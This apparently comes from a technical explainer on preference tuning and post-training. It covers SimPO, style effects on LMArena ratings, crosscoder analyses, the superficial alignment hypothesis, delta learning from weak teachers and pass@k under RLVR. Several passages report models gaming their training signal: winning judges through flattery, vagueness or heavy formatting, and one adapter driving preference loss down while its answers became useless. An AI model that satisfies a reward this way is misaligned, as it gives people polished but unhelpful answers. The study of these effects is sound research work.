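SimPO, or simple preference optimization, is a relative of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). In the notation of the DPO loss, with |y| as the length of a response in tokens, it minimises

loss = −log σ( (β / |y₁|) log π(y₁ | x) − (β / |y₂|) log π(y₂ | x) − m )

Like Tülu 3's variant of DPO, SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length. It also includes a margin m, which pushes the preferred response's score clearly above the rejected one's. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model.

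The SimPO team applied their method to Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used training pairs built from language models' responses, which a reward model had ranked. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the LMArena ratings of the original and SimPO-trained models, with and without style control.

| Category | Gain (points) | Gain with style control |
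|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Creative writing | +33 | +26 |
| Multi-turn conversation | +27 | +20 |
| Hard prompts | +25 | +17 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Instruction-following | +12 | +8 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the improvements may be largely superficial. That fits the results for coding, where two thirds of the gain disappears, and mathematics, where the gain becomes a loss, but not the overall rating, which keeps three quarters of its gain. All of these differences are small. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of the time, and a 12-point deficit to winning about 48%. The comparison also has no confidence intervals. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the intervals for single models reach 5 to 10 points on either side, and a category such as mathematics uses only part of the votes, so the reversal in mathematics could be due to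 chance.

The reversal also doesn't show a loss of mathematical skill. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models on GSM8K, which is scored against an answer key, and the score rose from 75.7 to 77.8. Voters may have liked the tuned model's solutions less apart from their presentation, or the regression may have discounted steps that made the solutions better. The rise in the MMLU score, from 33.9 to 58.2, is harder to take at face value because the first score is not far above the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. A problem with the form of the answers, like those that Lyu found, is a more likely explanation for the rise than a sudden gain in knowledge.

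### Looking for the change inside the model

Ratings show only which responses won, so Boughorbel and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of two models into one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to French text or to requests for code. For each feature, the crosscoder learns a vector d₁ for the first model and d₂ for the second. The relative size of the two vectors places the feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

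Δ = ½ · ( (‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖) + 1 )

A value near 0 means only the first model has the feature, a value near 1 means only the second has it, and 0.5 means both represent it equally strongly.

The direct comparison of Gemma-2-9b-it with its SimPO version used 114,688 crosscoder features. No feature fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, and most lay between 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers infer that SimPO may have adjusted preferences among existing behaviours without building new internal concepts. That would be consistent with either better intent-following or a change of style. The evidence for this inference is weak, though, because a crosscoder can miss features, the team looked at only one layer, and a model can use an existing feature in new contexts without changing the feature's vector.

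The team then used two crosscoders to compare each tuned model with the shared base model. They found 92 features in the SimPO model and 113 in Gemma-2-9b-it that the base model lacked. Claude 3 Opus read the texts that activated each feature and sorted the features into categories. The paper reports the results as percentage changes, such as a 32.8% increase in safety features. It gives shares of the total but no raw counts. The shares match whole numbers out of 89 for the SimPO model and 112 for Gemma-2-9b-it, slightly below the stated totals.

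| Category | Gemma-2-9b-it (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Specialized capabilities, including code | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Instruction-following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The number of safety features thus rises by only one. Most of the 32.8% increase in their share comes from the smaller total, since an unchanged 18 features out of 89 would already be a 26% increase. If we treat the features as independent draws, the 95% interval for the difference in shares runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points. The larger percentage changes involve even fewer features. If the six instruction-following features were divided between the two lists at random, the SimPO list would get four or more about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumption, it would get at most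 one of the five hallucination features about as often.

These counts are too small to explain why voters preferred one model, though they can help in choosing what to test next. The paper links the 151.7% rise to better-structured responses, but instruction-following had one of the smallest gains on LMArena. Counting features also doesn't measure how strongly the model uses them. The direct comparison found nothing unique to either tuned model, so the two lists may largely describe the same features.

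Ferrao and colleagues froze Gemma-2-9b-it and used the SimPO loss to train a small adapter that turned the model's internal features up or down. They then switched off the adapter's control over one group of features at a time. The loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without control of 1,889 features for style and formatting, but only to 2.67 without control of 2,920 features for matters such as honesty and safety. Adjusting style was evidently an easier way to fit the preference data than adjusting the second group.

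With the adapter, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2% and its GSM8K score fell to zero, although its preference loss was lower than that of the released SimPO model. A model can therefore satisfy this objective through style while its answers become useless. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary SimPO training, which left GSM8K intact, works the same way.

### When is a clearer answer a better answer?

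In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert argues that style is bound up with the information it conveys and that people value it for itself, so a model that becomes more enjoyable to use has improved. On this view, style isn't just a distortion, and controlling for it removes part of what preference tuning is meant to achieve. But Lambert also criticises developers who tune small models to be long-winded and then publish AlpacaEval scores that he thinks nobody should believe.

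One way to separate the two cases is to change only the form of an answer and see whether people share the judge model's preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models strongly preferred answers in list form, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so most people must have liked the lists too. With vague answers and needless jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A tuned model that wins by using lists may therefore be giving readers something they want, while one that wins by flattery or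 vagueness is more likely to be exploiting the judge.

Not all judge models strongly favor markdown, however. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five judge models chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Soumik concludes that formatting offers no real advantage in readability, but 30 pairs are too few to rule one out. GPT-4o rated the preference pairs used to train Tülu 3, so a preference for markdown may have influenced that training less than the other judges' results would suggest.

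Soumik also separated two kinds of length difference. When the longer answer only expanded on the same content, Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured it, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. When the shorter answer was the longer one cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A length correction based on token counts treats both cases the same.

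Whether formatting helps also seems to depend on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues found that responses with bold text won more often for explanations, summaries and advice, but not for translations, where emphasis has little purpose. Responses with code blocks won more often for code and less often for ordinary writing. They sorted the prompts only roughly, by keyword. They also cite a 2018 review of 103 studies by Schneider and colleagues, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they learned. Learners in those studies were not choosing between chatbots, but the finding is a reason to think that clear layout can make an answer more useful as well as more attractive.

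A clearer answer is better when its form helps the reader find, check or use what it says, but a vote shows only that the reader liked it. In the Compar:IA data, the link between bold text and winning was about three quarters weaker in conversations of several turns, where voters had seen more of each model's work. This may be because voters rely partly on formatting when they have less evidence to judge by. Users chose whether to continue, however, so the difference could also reflect the kinds of question that lead to longer conversations.

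The second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment illustrates both sides of Lambert's argument. In the first round, the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last with a model whose median answer was 61 tokens. The agent then received people's votes on those answers and trained the model further, and the median rose to 508 tokens. The model's style-controlled rating deficit against NVIDIA's own tuned version of the same base model shrank from 207 points to 35. That rating already adjusts for length, so the added words probably included content that people wanted, though the adjustment may also be inaccurate for very short answers.

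With style control, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra was level with NVIDIA's, at 1,061 points to 1,054. Without style control, NVIDIA's model led by 93 points. NVIDIA's model also won 39 of 65 direct contests in a final set and lost 18. A developer who wants to know whether the content has caught up would look at the style-controlled scores, while someone choosing an assistant might reasonably care more about the scores without style control.

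## Can training on weak examples bring out skill a model already has?

Changes in answer form and style don't explain every gain. When a model gets more grade-school problems right under a fair answer extractor, training either taught it something or elicited a skill it already had. One way to tell is to limit what the training can teach, by using only a thousand examples, adjusting only a handful of parameters, or training on answers from weaker models. If the score still rises, the model seems to have had the skill already. That inference is fairly safe when the update is tiny, but much less so when the training data are plentiful, even if they are poor.

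### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their term for the later training, teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

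"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used SFT to train a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Because the study mainly measured people's preferences, the result is better evidence about conversation than about mathematics.

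A small update is stronger evidence of existing skill than a small dataset, because the update's size limits what it can contain. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a correction computed from a few trained numbers and some fixed random matrices. They trained those numbers with RLVR, not preference tuning. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. A method for solving word problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must have had one already.

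Part of that rise may be format fitting. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure they took from another team's paper, and training 13 parameters raised it only to 91.8%. The starting figure less easily explains the gains on harder tests. The score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

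Training the same 13 parameters with SFT reached 83% on GSM8K, and SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RLVR. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model store every detail of an example, relevant or not, whereas a reward only marks a response right or wrong. A preference label is about as brief as that reward, but DPO also trains on the full text of two stored responses. It is therefore unclear whether DPO would behave more like SFT or RLVR, and the paper doesn't test DPO.

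Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples of good assistant responses. When responses to 1,000 instructions were rated for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

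To see what tuning had changed, Lin and colleagues also had a tuned Llama 2 model write a response, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the text before it. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". These results are suggestive, but they understate what tuning did. The base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, including any early decision to work through the problem in steps. A single token can also determine whether a solution is correct, even if nearly all the others are the same.

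### Does performance stop rising?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on many tasks keep rising as the number of examples grows, rather than soon levelling off as they should if a few examples were enough. They ran SFT on base models from the Llama and Mistral families with up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or multi-step question answering. Accuracy rose more and more slowly but did not flatten, following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve.

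The same team showed that a judge's preferences can be very misleading on this point. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to those problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time.

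Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They conclude that post-training improves reasoning itself, partly because the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting errors (r² = 0.93). Those correlations rest on only four versions of each model, so the difference between them means little. The falling error counts are better evidence, but they don't settle whether the models already had the skill, because a latent skill might also take thousands of examples to elicit fully.

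One side experiment illustrates how a score can rise without new knowledge. It used questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version trained on multi-step questions answered 32% correctly, although its training data contained nothing about those events. The extra correct answers must have come from better use of older knowledge or from better guesses.

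In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert keeps the idea of elicitation but rejects the word "superficial". He accepts that a few thousand examples can greatly change scores on chat benchmarks, though he objects that these changes don't always carry over to harder tasks. His main counterexample is a base model that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, writes long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks this training strengthens behaviour latent in the model, but he doesn't regard the result as a matter of style.

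The opposing view is that post-training teaches specific skills. As evidence for it, Lambert cites the OpenMathInstruct 2 dataset, where performance kept improving as the number of training examples grew to 14.3 million. He answers that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can take a model further. He also grants that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, since the pretraining data may have contained it.

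Raghavendra, summarising his own work, proposes that a little SFT teaches a base model to reason in steps, whether or not the steps are right. Preference tuning, which provides a weaker signal, can then focus on accuracy because the style is already in place. If he is right, the same preference data would do more format fitting on a base model than on an SFT model like Tülu's.

### Measuring how much is missing

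Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides have been talking past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace both words with a length. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches δ on T. They define it twice, without and with access to a model's weights θ:

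C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use θ

information the model holds about the task = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

A program that solved grade-school problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to parse English, plan and calculate. A program that loads a good language model and adds a few worked examples can be short. The hypothesis is then that many tasks of practical interest require a long program from scratch but only a short one when the program can load a good model.

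Nobody can compute the shortest program, but it can be no longer than any program that works. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of adapter weights, so the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis became three ways of searching for a short program. When measuring a program's length, they counted the script and its data, but not standard Python libraries or the computation spent finding the program.

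The untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of about 545 bytes raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter version's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction-following needed larger programs, with IFEval scores reaching their maximum at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

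It seems unlikely that 545 bytes taught a model arithmetic, but they could have conveyed the answer format the test required. The low starting scores leave plenty of room for improvement from format alone. Because a short program can also specify an answer format, task complexity does not distinguish elicitation from format fitting.

The definition considerably weakens the earlier critique. Because it includes the target score δ, the same task can require only a short program to reach 70% but a very long one to reach 95%, and a score that keeps rising with more data no longer counts against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted as superficial only what a model gains from a change to its last layer. Such changes were enough for safety behaviour but left a gap on GSM8K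 and TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, other programs were both shorter and more accurate than a retrained last layer, so the gap doesn't show that the missing part was large.

In the same measurements, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 3 megabytes for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference to its scores. The comparison covers every stage of post-training, not just preference tuning, and the developers had included training data for both tests.

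The collapse in program length fits the view that post-training makes existing skill easier to reach. But the length would also drop if post-training had taught the skill from nothing, because the new information would then be in the weights. Latent skill has to be judged by how short a program the *pretrained* model needs, and that evidence is mixed. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K with the programs the researchers tried, and its best result needed 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The post-trained version reached 82.8%. The 24-point difference may be new skill, or the pretrained model may be able to close it with a program that nobody has found.

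### Preference pairs from weaker models

Geng and colleagues tested preference tuning directly, restricting the quality of the examples instead of the quantity. Under their delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it would write itself. The models that write the responses are the teachers, and the model being trained is the student.

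In a pilot study, researchers filtered UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, to remove every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either by DPO on the pairs or by SFT on the preferred responses alone. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
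| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weak responses made both models worse. Preferring them to still weaker ones made both slightly better.

Some preferred responses in that dataset might still have been better than the student's own. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average on the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with small gains on seven of them. The average fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs, and to 62.7 when they instead used SFT on the model's own answers. The gain therefore depends on the order of the pairs and isn't a general effect of running DPO. But the 0.4-point gain is smaller than some differences between two evaluations of the same Tülu model.

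The large gains come from the main experiment, which started with Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the prompts from its preference data, but used no strong models and no judge. A small Qwen 2.5 model wrote all the preferred responses, and the next smaller one wrote the rejected responses.

| Benchmark | Tülu before | 1.5B teacher | Tülu after 1.5B over 0.5B | 3B teacher | Tülu after 3B over 1.5B |
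|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 66.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 44.2 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.1 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 63.4 |

Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs worked as well as training on Tülu's original preference data, which relied on GPT-4o and models of 70 billion parameters and had brought the same model to 63.0. The result also didn't depend on the rule that labels the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o agreed with that rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Training with SimPO gave 62.4. With a different student, OLMo 2 7B, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.0.

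### Which gains needed no better teacher?

Average scores don't show how weak the teachers were on each benchmark. The 1.5B teacher scored well below Tülu on GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval, yet Tülu improved on them by 3.8, 1.3 and 1.2 points respectively. Only the GSM8K gain is clearly larger than the noise. On MATH, the teacher scored ten points higher than Tülu, so Tülu may simply have learned mathematics from it. MATH accounts for about two fifths of the total gain from these pairs, and scores on the other ten benchmarks rose by little more than a point on average.

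"Weak" describes the 3B teacher less well. Its overall average started level with Tülu's, and it was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which account for about 85% of Tülu's gain. IFEval is the clearest exception, since Tülu rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the teacher scored 64.0. GSM8K is nearly as clear, since the teacher started less than two points ahead and Tülu finished almost six points above it.

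Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, compare DPO with SFT using a third pair of teachers, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. The 3B model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below Tülu's 76.0. SFT on the 3B model's responses lowered Tülu's score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B model's responses lowered it to 46.4. DPO on the two sets together raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

The MATH scores are also relevant. Tülu scored between 39.9 and 42.6 whichever pairs it trained on, although the small teachers' own scores ranged from 39.6 to 63.1 and the original Tülu pairs came from much stronger models. If the teachers had been passing on mathematical skill, the better ones should have produced a better student. The similar final scores seem more likely to reflect a limit in the student, which would fit either a latent skill or a change in answer form. This is weak evidence, because the datasets shared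 their prompts and DPO keeps every student near its starting point.

Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs. In some, the 3B model was right and the 1.5B model was wrong. In others, the 3B model gave more detail. Even where a short answer would do, the larger model sometimes worked through the problem in steps while the smaller one only stated a result. A student model that learned to write out its steps could solve more problems without learning any new mathematics.

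Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's average score rose with the gap in ratings between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. Both responses in those pairs were far better than Tülu's own, and training made Tülu less likely to produce either, so the researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

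*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that delta learning also holds for mathematical reasoning, again with preferred responses that made the student worse under SFT. By contrast, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that training on pairs from 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of a search model called ZeroSearch lowered Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. That paper also checked labels based on model size against known answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Among those, the larger model was right in 84% to 89% of search pairs but only about 66% of reasoning pairs, so about a third of these reasoning pairs had the wrong answer labeled as preferred.

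The students in Geng and colleagues' work and in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) had at most 8 billion parameters. The method has still been used in production. Geng and Lambert report that the Olmo 3 team adopted pairs of this kind and that SmolLM3's developers arrived at a similar set-up. They also note that an SFT model that scores lower than another can end up well ahead of it after DPO, which suggests that a score before preference tuning is a poor guide to what a model can do.

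### The same mechanism amplifies style

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with more bold section headings, regardless of quality. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
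| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The results followed the same pattern as the benchmark experiments, but the effect was much larger. SFT pulled the model down towards its examples, while DPO pushed it far past them in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. After DPO, the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

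Outscoring the teacher is therefore not evidence of skill by itself. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu scored twice as high as its teacher on AlpacaEval 2. It may have become more helpful than its teacher, or it may have exaggerated some feature that the judge model scores highly. The GSM8K result is harder to explain this way, because answers are graded against a key and earn no credit for an attractive layout.

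Preference tuning can also pass on unintended differences. The 3B Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, with an average resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7, and Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu picked up the difference between the two Qwen models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B was harder to jailbreak than the 1B version, and their pairs also lowered Tülu's score, to 82.0. The researchers suspect that the shared prompts are partly responsible.

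### Why two weak teachers can teach something new

It is tempting to argue that if neither teacher was better than the student, the student can't have learned the skill from them and must have had it already. Geng and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt this. They analyse logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model that sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary through the space they lie in. A boundary is described by a direction, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one:

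accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° off. Suppose its teachers have accuracies of 70% and 60%, which puts them 54° and 72° off. For each point, the better teacher's label is the preferred response and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. Where the teachers agree, the two labels cancel and the student doesn't move. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all points, it moves in the direction

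u₁ − u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are arrows of length 1 pointing in the better and the worse teacher's directions. The part of this difference that points towards the truth is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are. A student that imitated the better teacher to the end would drop to 70%, but one that follows the difference can rise above 80%.

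The rest of u₁ − u₂ is noise from the teachers' mistakes. This noise does harm if it lines up with the student's error, which is unlikely because two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve this student if training stops before the noise builds up.

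The theorem guarantees an improvement but does not guarantee a large one. This student can reach only about 80.2% if the two teachers' mistakes are unrelated, but about 87% if the teachers err in the same direction, because the subtraction then cancels most of the noise. That may be one reason pairs from a single model family work well, though language models are much more complicated than this.

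The student in this example has no latent skill to bring out. Its boundary starts 36° from the right one, and it learns where the right one lies from the difference between the two teachers' labels, though neither teacher is worth imitating alone. A student can therefore learn something new without a stronger teacher, so a gain under those conditions doesn't prove that it already had the skill.

A simpler reason for doubt is that a teacher model that is worse on average can still be better on some problems. Tülu's SFT model missed 24% of the GSM8K problems, and the 1.5B Qwen model, which solved 66%, may well have solved some of those. On similar problems in the training data, the preferred responses could have contained correct methods that Tülu lacked. The experiment with Llama's own answers avoids this problem, but its gain was only 0.4 points.

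The 3B-over-1.5B set is also large. Its 264,806 pairs contain close to 400 million tokens of text, so they could teach a model far more than a 26-byte update or a 545-byte program could. Showing that Tülu already had the skill requires evidence from before preference tuning, such as whether it found the right answers when given many attempts at each problem.

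## Can repeated sampling show whether the skill was there before?

A model that has a skill but rarely shows it should show it if given enough attempts. Researchers can test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. When tuning has raised pass@1, they can give the untuned model 64 or 256 attempts at the same problems and check whether it solves as many as the tuned model. If it does, it could already write the right answers, and tuning made them more likely. If the tuned model still solves more however many attempts both models get, tuning may have added a new skill.

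Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for code-writing models:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

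C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) is 1,001 / 1,820, or 0.55, so the estimate of pass@4 is 45%. This estimator is unbiased. Putting the observed rate of 2/16 into the first formula instead gives 41%, and that shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average.

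A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k curves. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% for every k, while a model that solves each problem half the time exceeds 99% by k = 7.

### What reweighting alone would do

The exact solution of the preference-tuning objective multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, the correct answer's reward is 1 higher than a wrong answer's, and β is 0.5. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 3.17, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.76.

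| Attempts | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 51% | 94% |
| 8 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The tuned model solves as many problems with two attempts as the untuned model does with eight. The gap between them is 46 points at one attempt but almost zero at sixteen. If the untuned model gave every correct answer to a problem zero probability, tuning would leave those probabilities at zero, and neither model would solve the problem in any number of attempts.

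In this ideal case, if the reward favours correct answers, p rises on every problem where it was above zero and below one, and pass@k rises with it. But preference tuning may reward something else. If the judges preferred the wrong answer by the same margin, perhaps for its confident tone, the probability of the right one would drop from 0.3 to about 0.055, and pass@16 from 99.7% to 59%. So if a tuned model does worse at large k, either its reward favoured wrong answers or its training departed from the ideal case.

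Departures are likely in reinforcement learning because a model learns only from the responses it samples. *TailSFT* (2026) points out that the starting probability of a rewarded answer determines how much a model can learn from a prompt at first, although progress on easier prompts may later help with harder ones. The model being sampled also changes during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the starting model's range of good answers may not last, so a rare correct answer could disappear before training reinforces it.

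The KL penalty doesn't rule out such changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), a theoretical study of preference tuning, proves that an RLHF model's average divergence from its reference model is at most 2R′/β, where R′ limits the size of the learned reward. Because this limits only the average, individual responses can still become exponentially more likely.

### The dispute over mathematics

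Most of the evidence on this question concerns RLVR, not preference tuning. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR without SFT first. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already write, and that it narrows the set of problems the model can solve.

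A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely as the number of samples, k, grows. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 23% of the time in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of the six problems they could judge. Lucky guesses explain few of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

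Answer form is harder to rule out. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and report that these models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical responses but produced well-formed solutions given enough attempts. When the curves meet at large k, the gain at k = 1 may have come from elicitation or from format fitting, and repeated sampling can't distinguish the two unless the answer extractor is equally accurate on both models' answers.

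Later work mostly agrees that standard RLVR adds little at large k, but the narrowing is less consistent. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and gave each model 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Standard RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points.

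They explain this by the way GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, learns. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the weight

advantage = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems that it most needs to learn from are the ones that give it no signal. Cai and colleagues added three rounds in which the model first imitated a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems and then practised by RLVR on problems chosen for difficulty. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models.

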